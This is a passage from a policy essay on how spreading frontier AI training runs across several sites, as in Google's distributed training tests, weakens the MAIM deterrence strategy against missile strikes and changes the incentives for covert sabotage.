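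The team also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every half minute. With eight learners, the chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful training. The figure was 58 percent for a conventional system that can continue on only the surviving chips and 27 percent for one that cannot. At the same failure rate, a 5-billion-parameter model trained the new way did about as well on standard tests as a conventionally trained one. In separate experiments without simulated failures, models of up to 9 billion parameters trained the new way matched conventionally trained ones.

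A missile strike differs from these failures because the chips are lost permanently, but the result still matters for s. Suppose a run uses eight equal sites and has 60 days left when an attacker destroys one of them. If the other seven continue at full speed, the run finishes in about 69 days, so the attacker has started a conflict to delay it by about nine days.

Frontier models are much larger than the ones Google tested. A model with a trillion parameters is about 80 times the size of Google's 12-billion-parameter model, and if its learners exchanged pieces just as often, they would need up to roughly 400 gigabits per second. A company with its own fiber could easily provide that. Whether the quality would be as good at that size is less certain, although the team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

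The synchronizer is another possible weakness, since all the learners depend on it. But it runs on ordinary processors and needs far less computing than a learner, so a developer could keep a spare in another building. An attacker would also have to find the synchronizer before destroying it.

The largest training runs over the ordinary internet used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest frontier runs, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because these projects would struggle to gather enough chips. Efficiency also falls as participants are added. With an earlier version of Google's method, going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing.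 A state that fears the most capable models can still look for large data centers, though it may have to look for several at once.

Companies also have good reasons to keep building large campuses. A single site is easier to run, needs fewer permits and works with training methods that require constant communication. Epoch AI expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to divide training runs among sites mainly at 10 gigawatts or more. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) described the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's newest Muse models. For now, some of the most important targets are very large and easy to find.

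Microsoft's linked sites and Google's four regions are all in one country. Nobody has announced a frontier training run spread over several host countries, the arrangement that did most to protect the project in the invented example. A developer that tried it would need fiber across borders and permission to use chips in each country. More governments could also switch off part of the run, although the rest could continue.

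### What spread sites do to MAIM

Soon after Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM, Wildeford and Delaney argued that decentralized training could make strikes less certain to work, and that a developer could rebuild or move its training after an attack. A state that is not confident of stopping a project cannot credibly threaten to do so, especially if the strike might lead to nuclear war. Google's four-region test a year later makes the objection stronger, though not decisive for the largest models.

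*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses burying a data center at greater length than spreading it out. It estimates that building underground could take three to five times as long as building on the surface and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the project before it was finished. These are good reasons to doubt that a developer could protect a data center by burying it, but they do not apply to spreading the machines over ordinary sites, where Epoch AI estimates the extra network cost at under 1 percent. An attacker could still hit any one site but would have to hit more of them.

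Attacking more targets also means a more serious conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts a large-scale attack on many data centers among the "broader hostilities" at the top of its escalation ladder. A developer that spreads its training run over eight sites could therefore force an attacker to go to the top of that ladder to do what once took a single strike. If the sites are in neutral countries, the attacker would also draw those countries into the conflict, a danger UNIDIR describes for military computing.

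A defender of MAIM commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts much of this. The commenter thinks deterrence works now because frontier projects need a vast concentration of chips, and that states wanting stability should try to keep it that way. They might agree to keep their computing concentrated and not harden it, and a state could threaten any rival that started building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

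Such an agreement would be awkward to apply to private companies in several countries. Microsoft linked distant sites to find land and power, and Google's method can use idle chips wherever they are, so a rival could not assume that a company was preparing for an attack just because it trained in four places. Host states would object too, because concentrating the computing would leave most of them with less of it. The UAE has a more direct reason to refuse, since it began planning smaller, scattered sites after Iran's attacks. A threat by one state can therefore make a country harder for every other state to threaten.

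Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect data centers without revealing trade secrets, and that this might help "in the far future", when AI development is less centralized. Inspection would at least let the state making the threat learn which sites were working on the same training run. But the tests of 2025 and 2026 suggest that governments may need such a system sooner than that.

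Cyberattacks and other covert sabotage are less affected by distance. Every additional site has its own staff, landlord and network connections, any of which might give an attacker a way in. In a system like Google's, one compromised learner could send corrupted updates to the synchronizer, which would merge them into the shared model unless it detected them. Covert sabotage with a 0.4 chance of success and a cost of 10 on the invented scale would be worthwhile in all four rows of the table.

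The consequences could be much worse if the victim identified the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. But secrecy also weakens the threat, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, unaware that anyone wants it to stop.
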